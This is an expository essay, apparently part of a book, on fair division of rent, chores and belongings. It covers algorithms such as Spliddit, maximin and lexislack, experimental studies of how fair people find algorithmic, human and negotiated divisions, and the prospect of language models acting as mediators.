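Peters and colleagues propose a rule called lexislack. The slack between a person and another room is how much better off that person is in their own room than they would be in the other one, at the current prices. The rule chooses prices that make the smallest slack as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. The later steps matter because two housemates with identical valuations always have zero slack between their rooms, so maximizing only the smallest slack would not protect anyone else. At the robust prices,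 the smallest slack in the example is $150. Nobody will envy anyone unless the errors in one person's valuations add up to more than that, so Bob would still prefer his own room after finding the damp wall.

On 1,000 real problems from Spliddit, with random errors of up to 9 percent added to the valuations, the lexislack prices stayed envy-free significantly more often than the maximin prices. They did about as well as two more complicated rules that Peters and colleagues had tuned to the errors, and better than those rules when the errors were of a different kind.

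The two solutions are the same when there are two people and each person's values for the rooms add up to the full rent. At $650, Ana and Ben each have a slack of $100, so either could be wrong about the value of each room by $50 without causing envy. At $690, Ana would envy Ben if her true values were $680 and $320.

With three or more people, robust prices can make the benefits less equal. In the example, they leave Alice $100 ahead and the other two $250 ahead, while the maximin prices give all three the same benefit. Peters and colleagues tested their rule on simulated errors and didn't ask anyone to judge the results, but the ratings from Spliddit's users suggest that Alice would object. The maximin prices are the safer choice for people who already live in the flat and know what the rooms are worth to them. For people who have seen it only once, a mediator could ask for a range of values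 for each room, as Peters and colleagues suggest, and move away from equal benefits only if the ranges show that the maximin prices are likely to cause envy.

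## Algorithm, discussion or another person as the decider

In Gal and colleagues' study, Spliddit users compared two computed divisions of their rent. Without an algorithm, most households would settle the rent by talking, and some would ask a friend to decide. Experiments have compared algorithms with both alternatives, and the results seem to conflict. People who divided chores by talking rated the result much fairer than people who used Spliddit did, but in another experiment most participants chose an algorithm over a person to divide their earnings.

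### Chores by website or by talking

In spring 2016, Lee and Baykal followed their interviews with an experiment on real chores, running 33 sessions with 103 people in groups of two to five. Each group imagined that they shared a house and had come home to a messy kitchen just before a party. Groups of two or three had five jobs: washing eleven dishes, making tea and coffee twice, mopping the floor, sorting rubbish, and sorting 80 academic papers. Groups of four or five also made lemonade, sorted sweets into jars and filled ice-cube trays. People could share some jobs, such as sorting the papers.

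In 16 sessions, 50 people entered their preferences on Spliddit without consulting one another, and the site assigned the jobs. In the other 17 sessions, 53 people had ten minutes to divide the jobs by talking. Everyone rated the fairness of the division from 1 to 7 before doing the work and again afterward, and the two sets of ratings did not differ.

People who had talked rated their own share 6 on average, against 4.76 for those who had used Spliddit (p < 0.001). Those who had talked also rated the result for the whole group 6. For Spliddit's groups, the paper gives a mean of 4 with a standard error of 4.31, apparently a misprint, because ratings between 1 and 7 can't vary enough to produce such a large standard error. The test still shows a clear advantage for talking (F = 29.6, p < 0.0001). The mean was probably 4.31, because that test result implies a gap of about 1.7 points if the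 standard error was 0.22, as it was for the discussion groups.

Lee and Baykal expected the gap to depend on people's interpersonal power, which they measured with statements such as "I tend to lead a group discussion". People with little power rated the group's result about the same under both methods, while people with a lot of power thought discussion was noticeably fairer. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.05), and power made no difference to how people rated their own shares. Lee and Baykal suggest that the more powerful people shaped the group's criteria without trying to get the best jobs for themselves.

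Lee and Baykal also expected people who could program to trust Spliddit more, but the results weakly suggested the opposite (p = 0.07). People who knew little about programming rated their own shares about the same under both methods, and the more people knew, the less fair they found Spliddit's assignment. Lee and Baykal suspect that the programmers had expected to control the result by adjusting their inputs, or knew more about what such systems get wrong.

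In interviews, people who had discussed the division often judged the result by how the group had reached it. Fourteen of the 53 assumed that the others found their jobs fair because they had agreed to do them. One participant ended up with more work than expected but blamed nobody because they had volunteered for it. Groups also used information that Spliddit does not collect. Sixteen people mentioned skill or experience, including one who took the lemonade because he had juiced many lemons in kitchens. One group gave everybody a long job and a short one.

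The experiment can't show why discussion seemed fairer. The two methods produced different divisions of the work, and only people who talked could hear what others wanted, volunteer, or change the plan before it was final. Someone who has just agreed, in front of four other people, to wash the dishes may also be reluctant to call the arrangement unfair. The participants were strangers who would never share a kitchen again, so talking was probably easier for them than for housemates who had already argued about the dishes. A follow-up could give some groups a division that another group had reached by talking, and tell them that Spliddit had computed it. Ratings that stayed near 6 would mean that the division itself explains the gap, while lower ratings would mean that the way people reached it matters.

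### Choosing a decider and judging its decision

Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, let the people affected choose the decider. Of their 212 participants, nearly all students, 20 acted as human deciders and 192 could earn tokens by luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in grids) and talent (one puzzle from an intelligence test). The experimenters then paired the earners, and a decider could leave each kind of token as it was, split it evenly or give it all to one partner. Nobody knew yet how much money each kind of token was worth.

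The human decider was a stranger with no stake in the result, whose only instruction was to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used a survey of what 506 people thought was fair. For example, when one partner had 100 tokens from effort and the other had none, 76 percent of those surveyed left the tokens alone and 22 percent split them evenly, so the algorithm chose these options with probabilities of 76 and 22 percent. Participants knew that it used the answers of several hundred people, but not how.

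Each earner made this choice six times, with a different partner each time, and chose the algorithm in 64 percent of cases. They don't seem to have chosen it to avoid a biased human decider. In some sessions, both partners and the human decider knew which of two paintings the others preferred, a trivial difference that can lead people to favour their own group. Participants chose the algorithm 65 percent of the time when the decider shared only their partner's taste, and 63 percent when the decider shared only their own. They did notice the risk of favouritism, because they rated the results about a third of a point lower when these preferences were known.

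Participants saw the six results only after they had made all their choices. They then rated each result for satisfaction and fairness on seven-point scales. The table shows the estimated effects of three features of a decision, each with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the decision | Satisfaction | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|---|
| It fitted no fairness principle | −0.78 | −1.38 |
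| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |
| A person made it, not the algorithm | +0.25 | +0.24 |

Participants had mostly chosen the algorithm, but they rated human decisions slightly higher. The effect on fairness is marginally significant, and it falls to 0.12 and is not significant when the analysis includes further participants who had no choice of decider.

Decisions that fitted no principle had a much larger effect. Chugunova and Luhan recognised four principles: splitting everything, splitting nothing, splitting only what people got by luck, and splitting what they got by luck or talent but not by effort. Splitting the tokens from effort but not those from luck, for example, fits none of these. About 13 percent of the algorithm's decisions fitted no principle, compared with 3 percent of the human ones, because the algorithm drew an answer separately for each kind of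 token. If half of the people surveyed would split everything and the other half nothing, each person is consistent, but three separate draws produce eight equally likely combinations, four of which fit no principle.

Participants disliked inconsistent decisions equally, whoever made them. The 2022 working paper version of Chugunova and Luhan's *Ruled by robots* quotes one participant who gained from an inconsistent decision but still thought it unfair to the partner. Participants didn't, however, rate a decision as less fair for following a different principle from their own.

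Chugunova and Luhan's estimates suggest that making the algorithm more consistent would raise its fairness ratings only a little, although they expect it to overcome the lower ratings. The algorithm made inconsistent decisions about 10 percentage points more often than humans did, which lowered its perceived fairness by about 0.14 points on average (0.10 × 1.38). Apart from this effect, human decisions were rated a quarter point higher, so people might still rate a perfectly consistent algorithm slightly lower.

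Participants could choose the algorithm and then prefer human decisions without contradicting themselves. When choosing, they compared two descriptions, and a method based on several hundred people's views may have sounded more reliable than one stranger. Afterwards, they judged a particular result that might have left them with fewer tokens. Neither having a choice nor getting the decider they chose affected their ratings. They made all six choices before seeing any results, so they couldn't switch after a strange decision. Even if Ana and Ben both agree to let an algorithm divide their furniture, Ana may still reject the sofa-only split when she sees it.

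### A person who can set the rule aside

People may prefer a human decider when the algorithm can only apply a fixed rule. In an experiment in early 2020, pairs of students earned money by positioning sliders on a screen, and the computer doubled the earnings of one randomly chosen partner. Other participants, the deciders, had each picked one of six rules for dividing the joint earnings, and the computer had drawn one of their picks. Before starting work, the earners could pay ten cents to choose who would apply the drawn rule, without knowing which rule it was.

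| The human decider | Paid for the person | Paid for the computer | Had no preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| could change the rule freely (60 earners) | 55% | 18% | 27% |
| lost their whole fee by changing it (58 earners) | 14% | 19% | 67% |

The earners valued a person's freedom to depart from the rule. When using that freedom was very expensive for the decider, most earners didn't care whether a person or a computer applied the rule. But only 4 of the 20 deciders who could change the rule freely did so, and all four returned to the rule they had picked at the start. They seem to have been sticking to their original opinion rather than responding to what had happened to the pair.

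These results look like the reverse of Chugunova and Luhan's, possibly because their algorithm distinguished between luck, effort and talent, while this one applied a single unknown rule to every pair. This is only a guess, since the experiments differ in other ways too. Spliddit is closer to the single-rule algorithm. A friend dividing furniture could make an exception for Ben because he is moving into a dark room, but Spliddit's rule can't.

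### Tasks and labels

The type of task may also matter. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee, who ran the kitchen experiment with Baykal, distinguished mechanical tasks from "human" ones, which people think need intuition or subjective judgement. People judged algorithms as less fair and less trustworthy when the algorithms did human tasks, according to Chugunova and Luhan's summary of her findings. Dividing furniture involves both kinds of task. Finding the allocation with the largest product is mechanical, but most people would say that deciding whether Ben needs the lamp more than Ana does takes judgement.

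In *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022) varied how much of a decision a machine makes. They showed 1,598 online participants procedures for choosing where police search people for weapons, which pupils a school admits, and where refugees settle. Each participant saw one version of the procedure in all three settings and rated its fairness from 1 to 7 without learning the resulting decisions.

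| Who decides | Perceived fairness |
|---|---|
| An official who always does their own analysis as well as using the algorithm's | 5.20 |
| An official alone | 4.89 |
| An official who usually relies on the algorithm | 4.84 |
| The algorithm alone | 4.64 |

Participants also thought the combination of an algorithm and a careful official was the most accurate, which explains much of its lead. But the fully automated procedure remained the least popular even after Hermstrüwer and Langenbach controlled for perceived accuracy. The difference is modest. All four averages are above the scale's midpoint, and the algorithm alone scored only a quarter of a point below the official alone. These participants had nothing at stake, and public authorities differ from a mediator that two people have asked for help.

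Attributing the decision to an AI rather than a lecturer made no detectable difference in an experiment with people who did have something at stake. *AI-Based Decision Making* (Esch, Fares and colleagues, 2026) reports on 329 German students whose courses assigned them topics for presentations or projects. The students entered their preferences online, and the same matching algorithm assigned the topics in every course. In some courses, lecturers said that an AI had made the decision. In others, they said that they would make it themselves, and took a break of two or three minutes to make this believable.

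Students rated overall fairness between 3.66 and 3.79 out of 5 in all four versions of the experiment, which also varied whether the lecturer described the process as fair. The data were about five times more likely if the label had no effect on fairness than if it had one. Trust, satisfaction and outrage didn't depend on the label either. Fairness ratings did rise sharply with how favourable students thought their own topic was. Better topics may have made the process seem fairer, but students judged both afterwards, so feeling unfairly treated might also have made them think less of their topic.

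The experiment tested only the label, since no lecturer decided anything. It is good evidence that people don't reject a division they would otherwise accept just because they are told an AI made it, at least for low-stakes decisions like these. It doesn't show how students would have compared the algorithm's choices with a lecturer's own or with those reached by discussion in class.

### Taking turns

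Two people can also let a simple procedure decide. In *The Simpler, the Better*, Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin (2011) had 39 pairs of students use each of seven procedures to divide six $10 gift certificates for shops that both had said they liked. Each student rated all 64 possible divisions for fairness and satisfaction beforehand, then rated the divisions that each procedure produced. This allowed a comparison of ratings for the same division before and after a procedure had led to it.

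The simplest procedure was strict alternation, in which the two people take turns picking an item. It doesn't guarantee envy-freeness, but its divisions received higher average fairness ratings than those of four sophisticated procedures that do, including adjusted Knaster and adjusted winner. People were more satisfied with a division if they had used the procedure that produced it, and this held for all seven procedures. Using adjusted Knaster or one other sophisticated procedure also made the same division seem fairer, but not by enough to make up for the lower ratings of the divisions themselves. It made no difference whether the two people were friends or strangers.

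Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin then checked which properties of a division predicted its fairness ratings. Giving both people the same number of certificates was the strongest predictor of a high rating. Envy-freeness and equitability had no detectable effect, and Pareto optimal divisions were rated less fair, perhaps because they often gave one person more certificates.

The case against the sophisticated procedures is weaker than it looks because every certificate was worth $10, so equal numbers of certificates meant equal amounts of money. That wouldn't hold for goods of different value, such as a sofa and a lamp. The ratings also seem to have covered only who got which whole certificates, while adjusted Knaster's guarantees partly depend on a compensation payment.

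Taking turns can leave one person envying the other, as Ana and Ben's furniture shows. If Ana picks first and they alternate, she takes the sofa, Ben the desk, Ana the bike and Ben the lamp. Each has two items, but Ana has 70 points and Ben 45, and he would rather have her share. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin also tested balanced alternation, in which the order is Ana, Ben, Ben, Ana. Ben then takes the desk and the bike, which gives the envy-free sofa-and-lamp split. But if Ben went first and chose the desk, this order would give Ana the sofa and bike again. So an algorithm can help even people who prefer to take turns, by checking the result for envy before they take anything away.

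### Why discussion seemed fairer

Distrust of machines can explain only a small part of the gap in the kitchen. A person's decisions scored about a quarter of a point higher than an algorithm's in both Chugunova and Luhan's ratings and Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's scenarios. Discussion beat Spliddit by 1.24 points for people's own shares, five times as much. Lee's findings on human tasks suggest that distrust could matter more when a decision seems to need judgement. But the students in Esch and colleagues' experiment didn't care about the label, most of Chugunova and Luhan's participants chose the algorithm, and the earners with sliders cared little who applied a rule that neither decider was likely to change.

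Losing their say probably matters more to people. The kitchen interviews support this, since participants trusted divisions that people had volunteered for, and ratings of the group's result differed most between the methods among those used to leading discussions. Psychologists have long found that people accept decisions more readily when they have had some control over how they are made. But choosing the decider didn't improve anyone's ratings in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, though picking one of two deciders gives people much less say than discussing who does the dishes. Lee and Baykal could have tested this more directly in their earlier study, where about half of the groups discussed their preferences before using Spliddit, but they don't report whether those groups gave higher ratings.

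People may also object to the algorithm's rule. Groups that talked tried mostly to make the work even and keep it short, while Spliddit weighs each person's chores by how much that person dislikes them. Dupuis-Roy and Gosselin's participants wanted equal numbers of items, which none of the sophisticated procedures was designed to provide. But Chugunova and Luhan found that people tolerate a rule they wouldn't have chosen if they can see that the decider has followed it consistently. Spliddit followed its rule but may have looked arbitrary to people who couldn't see each other's numbers.

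Finally, people may dislike what they got. In Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, losing tokens lowered both satisfaction and perceived fairness. Both ratings changed again when participants learned what the tokens were worth, rising with the amount they earned. This explanation is harder to apply to the kitchen. Spliddit's groups probably rated the whole division even lower than their own shares, so disappointment with their own jobs can't fully explain their ratings. People who had talked also defended divisions that left them with more work.

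Losing a say and facing an unfamiliar rule seem the most likely explanations for the kitchen results, but this is a judgement based on separate experiments, none of which varied all four causes at once.

### When an algorithm is the better choice

Discussion works less well when one person dominates. A participant who took the lead in the kitchen experiment described asserting their credibility early and then getting their pick of the tasks. Another stayed quiet at first and washed the dishes because that task was still left. Lee and Baykal report that people with less power were generally comfortable letting others lead, but in a real household people may do so because they expect to lose the argument. People with little power rated discussion and the algorithm about equally fair for the group, so switching to an algorithm may barely change how fair the division seems to them, and it guarantees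 that their numbers count as much as anyone else's.

An algorithm also helps when people would be embarrassed to state their preferences to each other, such as telling a colleague that they deserve more credit or a bereaved brother that they want the piano. Some participants in Lee and Baykal's first study liked Spliddit because it spared them such conversations. People can also blame the result on the computer.

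People also prefer an algorithm when they suspect the human decider of bias. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite an experiment by Miller and Keiser in which Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture suggesting that the local police had few Black officers. Experiments on who should allocate scarce resources found that people generally prefer a human decider even though they think AI is more impartial, but prefer AI when reminded of human bias. Differences in taste in paintings didn't have this effect in Chugunova and Luhan's experiment, probably because they give people little reason to fear discrimination. For Ana and Ben, the algorithm becomes more attractive if the only friend who could decide is Ben's oldest friend.

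The case for an algorithm also gets stronger as the number of people and items grows. Five people can divide eight chores in ten minutes of talk, but a lecturer can't negotiate topics with a whole class. People may even prefer a computer for routine tasks. Chugunova and Luhan describe a field experiment at an Alibaba warehouse in which workers thought their lists of items to collect were fairer when a computer terminal gave them out than when a manager did. They also worked almost 20 percent more efficiently with the terminal.

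If Ana and Ben are on good terms and have four items to divide, they should probably talk before entering their numbers into the algorithm. If Ben usually gets his way, they should enter their numbers before talking, and do so separately, because a private form doesn't protect Ana if Ben is sitting beside her while she fills it in.

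## Explaining the result and letting people change it

If people in the kitchen experiment disliked Spliddit's divisions because they had lost their say and didn't know the rule, a mediator can try explaining how it arrived at a division and letting people change the result. Min Kyung Lee later tested both remedies.

### Control over the process and over the outcome

Psychologists use the term procedural justice for how fair people find the way a decision is made, as opposed to the decision itself. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker, who began this research in the 1970s, thought it depended on control. People have process control if they can influence what information the decider considers, and outcome control if they can reject or change the decision afterwards. Gerald Leventhal argued in 1980 that a fair procedure also needs a way to correct decisions, because even competent, well-meaning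 deciders make mistakes. Other psychologists found that voice, the chance to state one's opinion, makes outcomes seem fairer even when people speak after the decision is final.

*Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness* (Lee, Jain and colleagues, 2019) cites studies that link fair procedures to people keeping the agreements they negotiate. Spliddit gives people some control over the process, because they supply the numbers. But they can't give reasons for them, and anyone who dislikes the result can only ignore it.

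### Seventy-one people and some snacks

Lee and colleagues ran 23 sessions with 71 people in groups of two to seven. Each group divided three to twelve snacks and drinks, worth $1 to $5 each, which the participants kept. They entered their numbers on Spliddit without consulting each other, saw who got what, and rated the fairness of their own share and of the group's result from 1 to 7.

The researchers then showed them a step-by-step diagram of how the algorithm works, followed by a table of everyone's points for every item and each person's total, and asked for the ratings again. Next, each participant could rearrange the items on a screen that updated the totals, and the group discussed the result and could replace it. Everyone then gave a third set of ratings and an interview in private.

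The researchers split participants by their first rating, putting those who had given a 6 or 7 in one group and everyone else in another. In this table, the rows for all 71 people combine the two groups:

| | Result only | After the explanation | After the chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share: 44 people who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share: the other 27 | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
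| Own share: all 71 | 5.38 | 5.19 | 6.00 |
| Group's result: 28 people who first rated it 6 or 7 | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Group's result: the other 43 | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |
| Group's result: all 71 | 4.79 | 5.04 | 5.92 |

The explanation seems to have disappointed people who began content and reassured those who didn't, but some of this would have happened without it. Ratings vary a little from one moment to the next, so people picked for a high first rating will tend to give a lower second one, and people picked for a low first rating will tend to give a higher one. The rows for all 71 people don't have this problem. There the explanation made little difference: it lowered the average rating for people's own shares by 0.2 and raised the average for the group's result by 0.25. The chance to change the division raised both by 0.8 or more.

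### Why the explanation cut both ways

The interviews suggest that the average changes were small because larger individual changes in opposite directions offset each other. Before the explanation, people had made up reasons for the result. One woman who got more items than the other person in her group wondered whether he had let her have them because she was a woman. The table showed that he had wanted only a few particular things. Another participant felt sorry for someone with two unappealing items until he saw how many points that person had given them. Sixteen people viewed the result more favorably when they saw that the totals were close.

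Forty-two people also came to feel responsible for the outcome. One had received her first choice and her least favorite item. She saw that she had given her least favorite item 50 points and the other person had given it none. She decided that she had in effect said she would take it.

But the same table also showed inequalities that nobody had noticed. Thirty people thought uneven totals were unfair, and in one group a participant's total was about a third of the others'. Fifteen people who got their favourite item had assumed that everyone else had too. The table showed that some people had spread their points widely while others had put everything on one or two items, and one participant thought a difference in strategy shouldn't change the result so much.

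People can agree to a rule without realising what it will do. Of the eight people who disagreed with the algorithm's definition of fairness, one had seen nothing wrong with maximising the product of everyone's points when the diagram explained it. He objected only when he saw that it could leave the totals further apart than necessary.

### Why the chance to change it helped

Lee and colleagues report that all 23 groups thought the division fair once they had the chance to adjust it, though only five changed it. Seventeen participants said they had tried to improve the division but couldn't. One concluded, "I guess there's not a better way to arrange it."

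The discussion brought out things that people couldn't express through points. One woman explained that she wanted an item for her flight, and another participant then thought she should have it. Forty-five people said they understood the others' preferences better, and eight mentioned generous offers, some of which led to no change. One participant was touched when someone offered her two items to make up for her low total, though she turned them down.

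The experiment can't show whether control itself raised the ratings, because every group went through the phases in the same order. By the third set of ratings, participants had also talked to each other, had more time to get used to their share, and had already answered the same questions twice. In the kitchen experiment, people who had only talked rated their own shares 6 on average, the same as these participants did at the end. A better test would let some groups talk without being able to change the division, let others change it without talking, and have the rest wait and rate it again.

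Random drift alone is still an unlikely explanation for the third ratings, because the people who were content at first and then rated their own shares lower returned almost exactly to their original ratings.

### Blaming yourself and obeying the score

Twelve participants blamed bad results on the people who had entered the numbers, not on the algorithm. "If you feel it's unfair, that's your fault," one said. That is often untrue. If Ana blames her own numbers for losing the lamp, she overlooks the designer's choice of maximum Nash welfare over leximin. Lee and colleagues suspect that their table encouraged participants to blame the inputs, because it showed inputs and outputs but nothing about the algorithm.

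Displaying points also discouraged people from changing the division or complaining about it. In one group, a participant who had received a single item wanted to give it to someone who valued it more, and that person wanted to accept. A third participant remarked that the giver's total would drop a lot, which made the intended recipient uncomfortable, and the group left the division unchanged. Eleven people found it hard to go against the totals. Seven others found it hard to complain, including a woman who was unhappy with her share but thought she couldn't say so because everyone could see that it was her second choice.

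Lee and colleagues suggest replacing the numbers with something vaguer, such as circles of different sizes, because people reacted to gaps as small as 50 points in 1,000. But a vaguer display would be harder to check, and someone who suspects a mistake needs the exact numbers.

They also warn that letting people explore alternatives could make an algorithm look fairer than it is. If fairness ratings rise whether or not anything changes, a company could improve its ratings by adding an appeal button that never alters a decision. An honest mediator needs to record how often people ask for a change and how often they get one.

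### Answering "why not this instead?"

Lee and colleagues explained the whole division to everybody, but the program in *Why didn't you allocate this task to them?* (Zahedi, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) explains it only to people who object, and only by responding to the alternative they propose. The program divides tasks by simulating a negotiation in which team members take turns making offers, and each refuses an offer if holding out would leave them with less work. When someone proposes a different division, the program shows how the negotiation would continue from there, using the real amount of work each task takes each person, and that the objector would end up no better off.

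The researchers asked 38 students to imagine being a sous-chef sharing three tasks with a chef, or a senior student sharing five tasks with a junior one. Most thought the program's division fair. Those who preferred an alternative rated three explanations from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Cooking: easy to understand | Cooking: convincing | Class project: easy to understand | Class project: convincing |
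|---|---|---|---|---|
| The others wouldn't accept your alternative | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| All costs for every possible division | 4.3 | 4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| The negotiation that would follow | 4.5 | 4 | 3.8 | 4.4 |

A bare assurance was easy to understand but convinced few people. The full list of costs worked for three tasks, which two people can divide in 8 ways, but less well for five, which they can divide in 32. Only people who objected gave ratings, so each average comes from fewer than 19 people. Nobody had to do the tasks. Another 40 students saw only the negotiation in a third scenario, and those who objected found it only moderately convincing. It may have seemed more convincing earlier because people saw it next to weaker explanations.

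In Zahedi and colleagues' simulations, people who underestimated their teammates' costs needed longer explanations, and people who overestimated them had nothing to object to. This fits the snack experiment, where many complaints were based on wrong guesses about what the others wanted. If Ben assumes that Ana doesn't care about the sofa, telling him how the algorithm works won't help much.

### Explaining shares of joint earnings

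The Shapley value is a common way to divide money that people earn together, and Spliddit uses it to split shared cab fares. Each person gets the average amount they add by joining the group, over all the orders in which the members could join one at a time. Suppose Rosa has a right glove, Leo and Lina each have a left one, and a pair sells for $12. Rosa completes a pair unless she arrives first, which happens in two of the six orders, so she gets 4/6 of $12, or $8. Leo completes a pair only if Rosa comes first and he comes second, which happens in one order, so he gets $2, as does Lina. Many people would find it strange that Rosa's glove earns four times as much as Leo's or Lina's.

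Nizri, Azaria and Hazon, in *Improving the Perception of Fairness in Shapley-Based Allocations*, explain such results by breaking them into pieces that are easy to accept:

| Piece | Rosa | Leo | Lina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa and Leo can earn $12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Rosa and Lina can earn $12 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Together they earn $12, not $24 | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 2 |

In each piece, the people who contribute do so equally and share equally. The researchers showed 630 people on Mechanical Turk divisions of this kind for six imaginary groups, with one of six explanations, and asked how fair each division was on a seven-point scale. With the full explanation by pieces, the average rating was 5.32, close to the 5.8 or so that people gave to single pieces in a preliminary test. Ratings were significantly higher with the full explanation than with no explanation, Spliddit's general description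 of the method, or two simpler explanations. They were not significantly higher than with the same pieces shown without any words, so the arithmetic probably accounted for most of the improvement. *Explainable Shapley-Based Allocation (Student Abstract)* (Nizri, Hazon and Azaria, 2022) describes an earlier test with 210 people that also found an advantage over a general explanation.

Ratings were lower in the groups whose explanation included a negative piece, like the one in the third row. For the gloves, the researchers prove that every set of such pieces includes a negative one. The participants were judging the earnings of strangers called a, b and c, so Leo may be harder to persuade about his own $2.

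People don't always need to understand a method to accept it. *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a workshop whose participants used a voting algorithm to make a joint decision and could trace their own contribution in a table of results. The organisers revealed the outcome late in the day and had to rush the explanation. Several participants wanted a fuller one, but most accepted the procedure as fair without fully understanding it. Their trust may have been justified, but they would presumably have trusted a flawed method as readily.

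### Three ways to show Ana and Ben their result

After choosing the sofa-and-lamp split, the mediator could start by stating the rule: "By your own points, neither of you would prefer the other's share, and no other division that meets this condition has closer totals." Each person can use their own points to check that they wouldn't prefer the other's share. Neither learns the other's points, so they have to trust the mediator about the totals.

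Alternatively, it could show them the full table:

| | Ana's points | Ben's points | Goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofa | 50 | 30 | Ana |
| Lamp | 10 | 15 | Ana |
| Desk | 20 | 30 | Ben |
| Bike | 20 | 25 | Ben |
| Total received | 60 | 55 | |

Ben can see from the table that the lamp went to the person who wants it less. The mediator can reply that giving it to him would make the totals 50 and 70, but Ben now has a complaint he might never have thought of. The sofa-only split would give every item to whoever values it more, but then the table would show Ana that she has 20 points fewer than Ben, so she would have a reason to object instead.

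The mediator could also invite Ana and Ben to improve the division themselves. There are eight ways to move one item or swap two, and each gives at least one person fewer points. Of these, only moving the lamp to Ben leaves neither person envious. After trying the changes for a minute or two, they would know that their real choice is who gets the lamp, and they could talk about Ben's dark room. But if the screen shows both totals, Ben learns Ana's numbers anyway. When he drags the lamp to his side and her total falls from 60 to 50, he knows that she gave it 10 points. The screen could instead show each person their own total and whether the change would leave the other worse off.

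I would start with the rule, then offer the screen, and show the full table only if both of them ask for it.

### Who may change what

A mistake in the input needs different treatment from a change of mind about the result. If Ana typed 5 for the lamp instead of 10, or the list omitted the bookcase, the mediator can correct the error and run the rule again, and every guarantee then holds for the corrected numbers. Leventhal had this kind of appeal in mind. The correction needs the other person's agreement, because people who have seen the other side's numbers tend to change their own, as Schneider and Krämer found. Changing the division itself gives people more control but puts the guarantees at risk, and the size of that risk depends on four choices.

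**Private or visible valuations.** Showing people each other's numbers corrects their wrong guesses, but it also helps anyone who wants to misreport, if not this time, then when the same household divides its chores again the next month. Keeping the numbers private doesn't fully prevent misreporting. Psomas and Verma (2022), in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations*, note that even for two people, no rule that gives out every item without using chance can both be envy-free up to one item and make honesty everyone's best policy. They also prove that maximum Nash welfare fails a weaker test, because a person can sometimes improve their best or worst possible result by lying, without knowing anyone else's numbers. For example, if Ana puts all 100 points on the sofa, any division that gives it to Ben has a product of zero, so she is sure to get it unless Ben does the same.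 Taking turns in a fixed order passes this weaker test and is always envy-free up to one item, so it may suit people who know each other's tastes and divide things often.

**Individual or group changes.** Lee and colleagues had each participant draft an alternative alone before the group talked. This gives quieter people a proposal to put forward, and the original division keeps its guarantees as long as the drafts are only proposals. Group changes can take account of things like a dark room or a flight, but the agreed division may be neither envy-free nor Pareto optimal by the numbers people entered. That may not matter if the numbers left out the reason for the change. The mediator should tell the group which guarantee the new division breaks and let them go ahead.

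Changing a division could require the agreement of anyone who would lose an item, or only a majority vote. For Ana and Ben the two rules are the same, because neither can outvote the other. Among three people, two could vote to share out the third's belongings, so majority rule doesn't guarantee anyone a minimum share. If nobody can lose an item without agreeing to it, everyone keeps a proportional share unless they choose to give it up. But this veto doesn't guarantee that the division stays envy-free. Suppose a woman values her own share at 40 points and the other two at 30 each. If one of the others gives everything to the other, she still has her 40 points but now envies a share worth 60 to her. Giving her a veto over gifts between other people would prevent this, but it would also let her block a present that both of them want. I think it is better to let people give things away freely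 and accept the envy. A veto over losing one's own items also favours whoever did well in the original division. Ana, for example, can refuse to discuss the lamp.

**One revision or many.** Several small changes are easier to discuss than one big one, and people can stop if something goes wrong. But a division can be fair at the start and the end and unfair on the way. Igarashi, Kamiyama and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability of Fair Allocations via Sequential Exchanges*, give an example with two people and eight items:

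| | Items 1 and 2 | Items 3 to 6 | Items 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1's points for each | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Person 2's points for each | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Person 1 starts with items 1, 2, 7 and 8, and person 2 has the other four. This division is envy-free up to one item, and it would still be if they traded their whole shares. But they can't make that trade by swapping one item at a time without breaking the guarantee at the first step. If person 1 swaps item 1 for item 3, her share is worth 5 points to her and the other is worth 9, or 6 without its best item. If she swaps item 7 for item 3 instead, person 2's share is worth 3 points to him and the other is worth 4 without its best item. With three or more people, it can be extremely hard for a computer even to work out whether there is a sequence of swaps that keeps the guarantee at every step.

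Some fair divisions can be reached only through unfair steps, so a mediator that blocked every unfair step would rule them out. When people are dividing furniture, it is better to let them make several changes and check only the final division, since nobody has to live with the steps in between. When a household adjusts its chores a little every week, people live with each step for a week, so the mediator should check every one.

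## Language models as mediators

Ana and Ben have so far had to fit their dispute into a form with four items and 100 points each. If the mediator is a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to hold a conversation, they can explain their complaints in their own words. Ben can write that his new room is dark and that he is tired of always giving way. The model can ask what he would give up for the lamp, put his case to Ana, propose terms and argue for them. Much of its appeal is that it can take account of reasons that Spliddit's forms had no place for.

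A language model can write as fluent an argument for a bad division as for a good one. Suppose it suggests that Ana take the sofa and bike and Ben the desk and lamp, because each then gets two things and Ben gets his light. By his own points Ben would rather have Ana's share, even though the proposal sounds balanced. Spliddit's algorithm provably meets its definition of fairness every time, but nobody has proved anything similar about the text a language model produces. The model's proposal carries a guarantee only if a program computes the division from both sides' numbers, or at least checks it against them. With four items the check takes an instant, and current models can write and run the program. The guarantee therefore depends on whether the mediator has to run the program before proposing anything.

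### Model alone, model with a solver, model as facilitator

A language model can mediate alone by reading both sides' accounts, proposing terms and defending them. This lets it handle issues that have no point values, such as an apology. But nobody can verify that the result is fair, because there are no numbers to check it against.

Alternatively, the model can act as an interpreter for a solver, an ordinary program that computes the division. The model asks Ana and Ben about the furniture, writes down how much each of them values it, passes those numbers to the solver, and explains the result. The solver's fairness guarantee holds only for the numbers the model wrote down, which may differ from the ones Ben would have entered himself.

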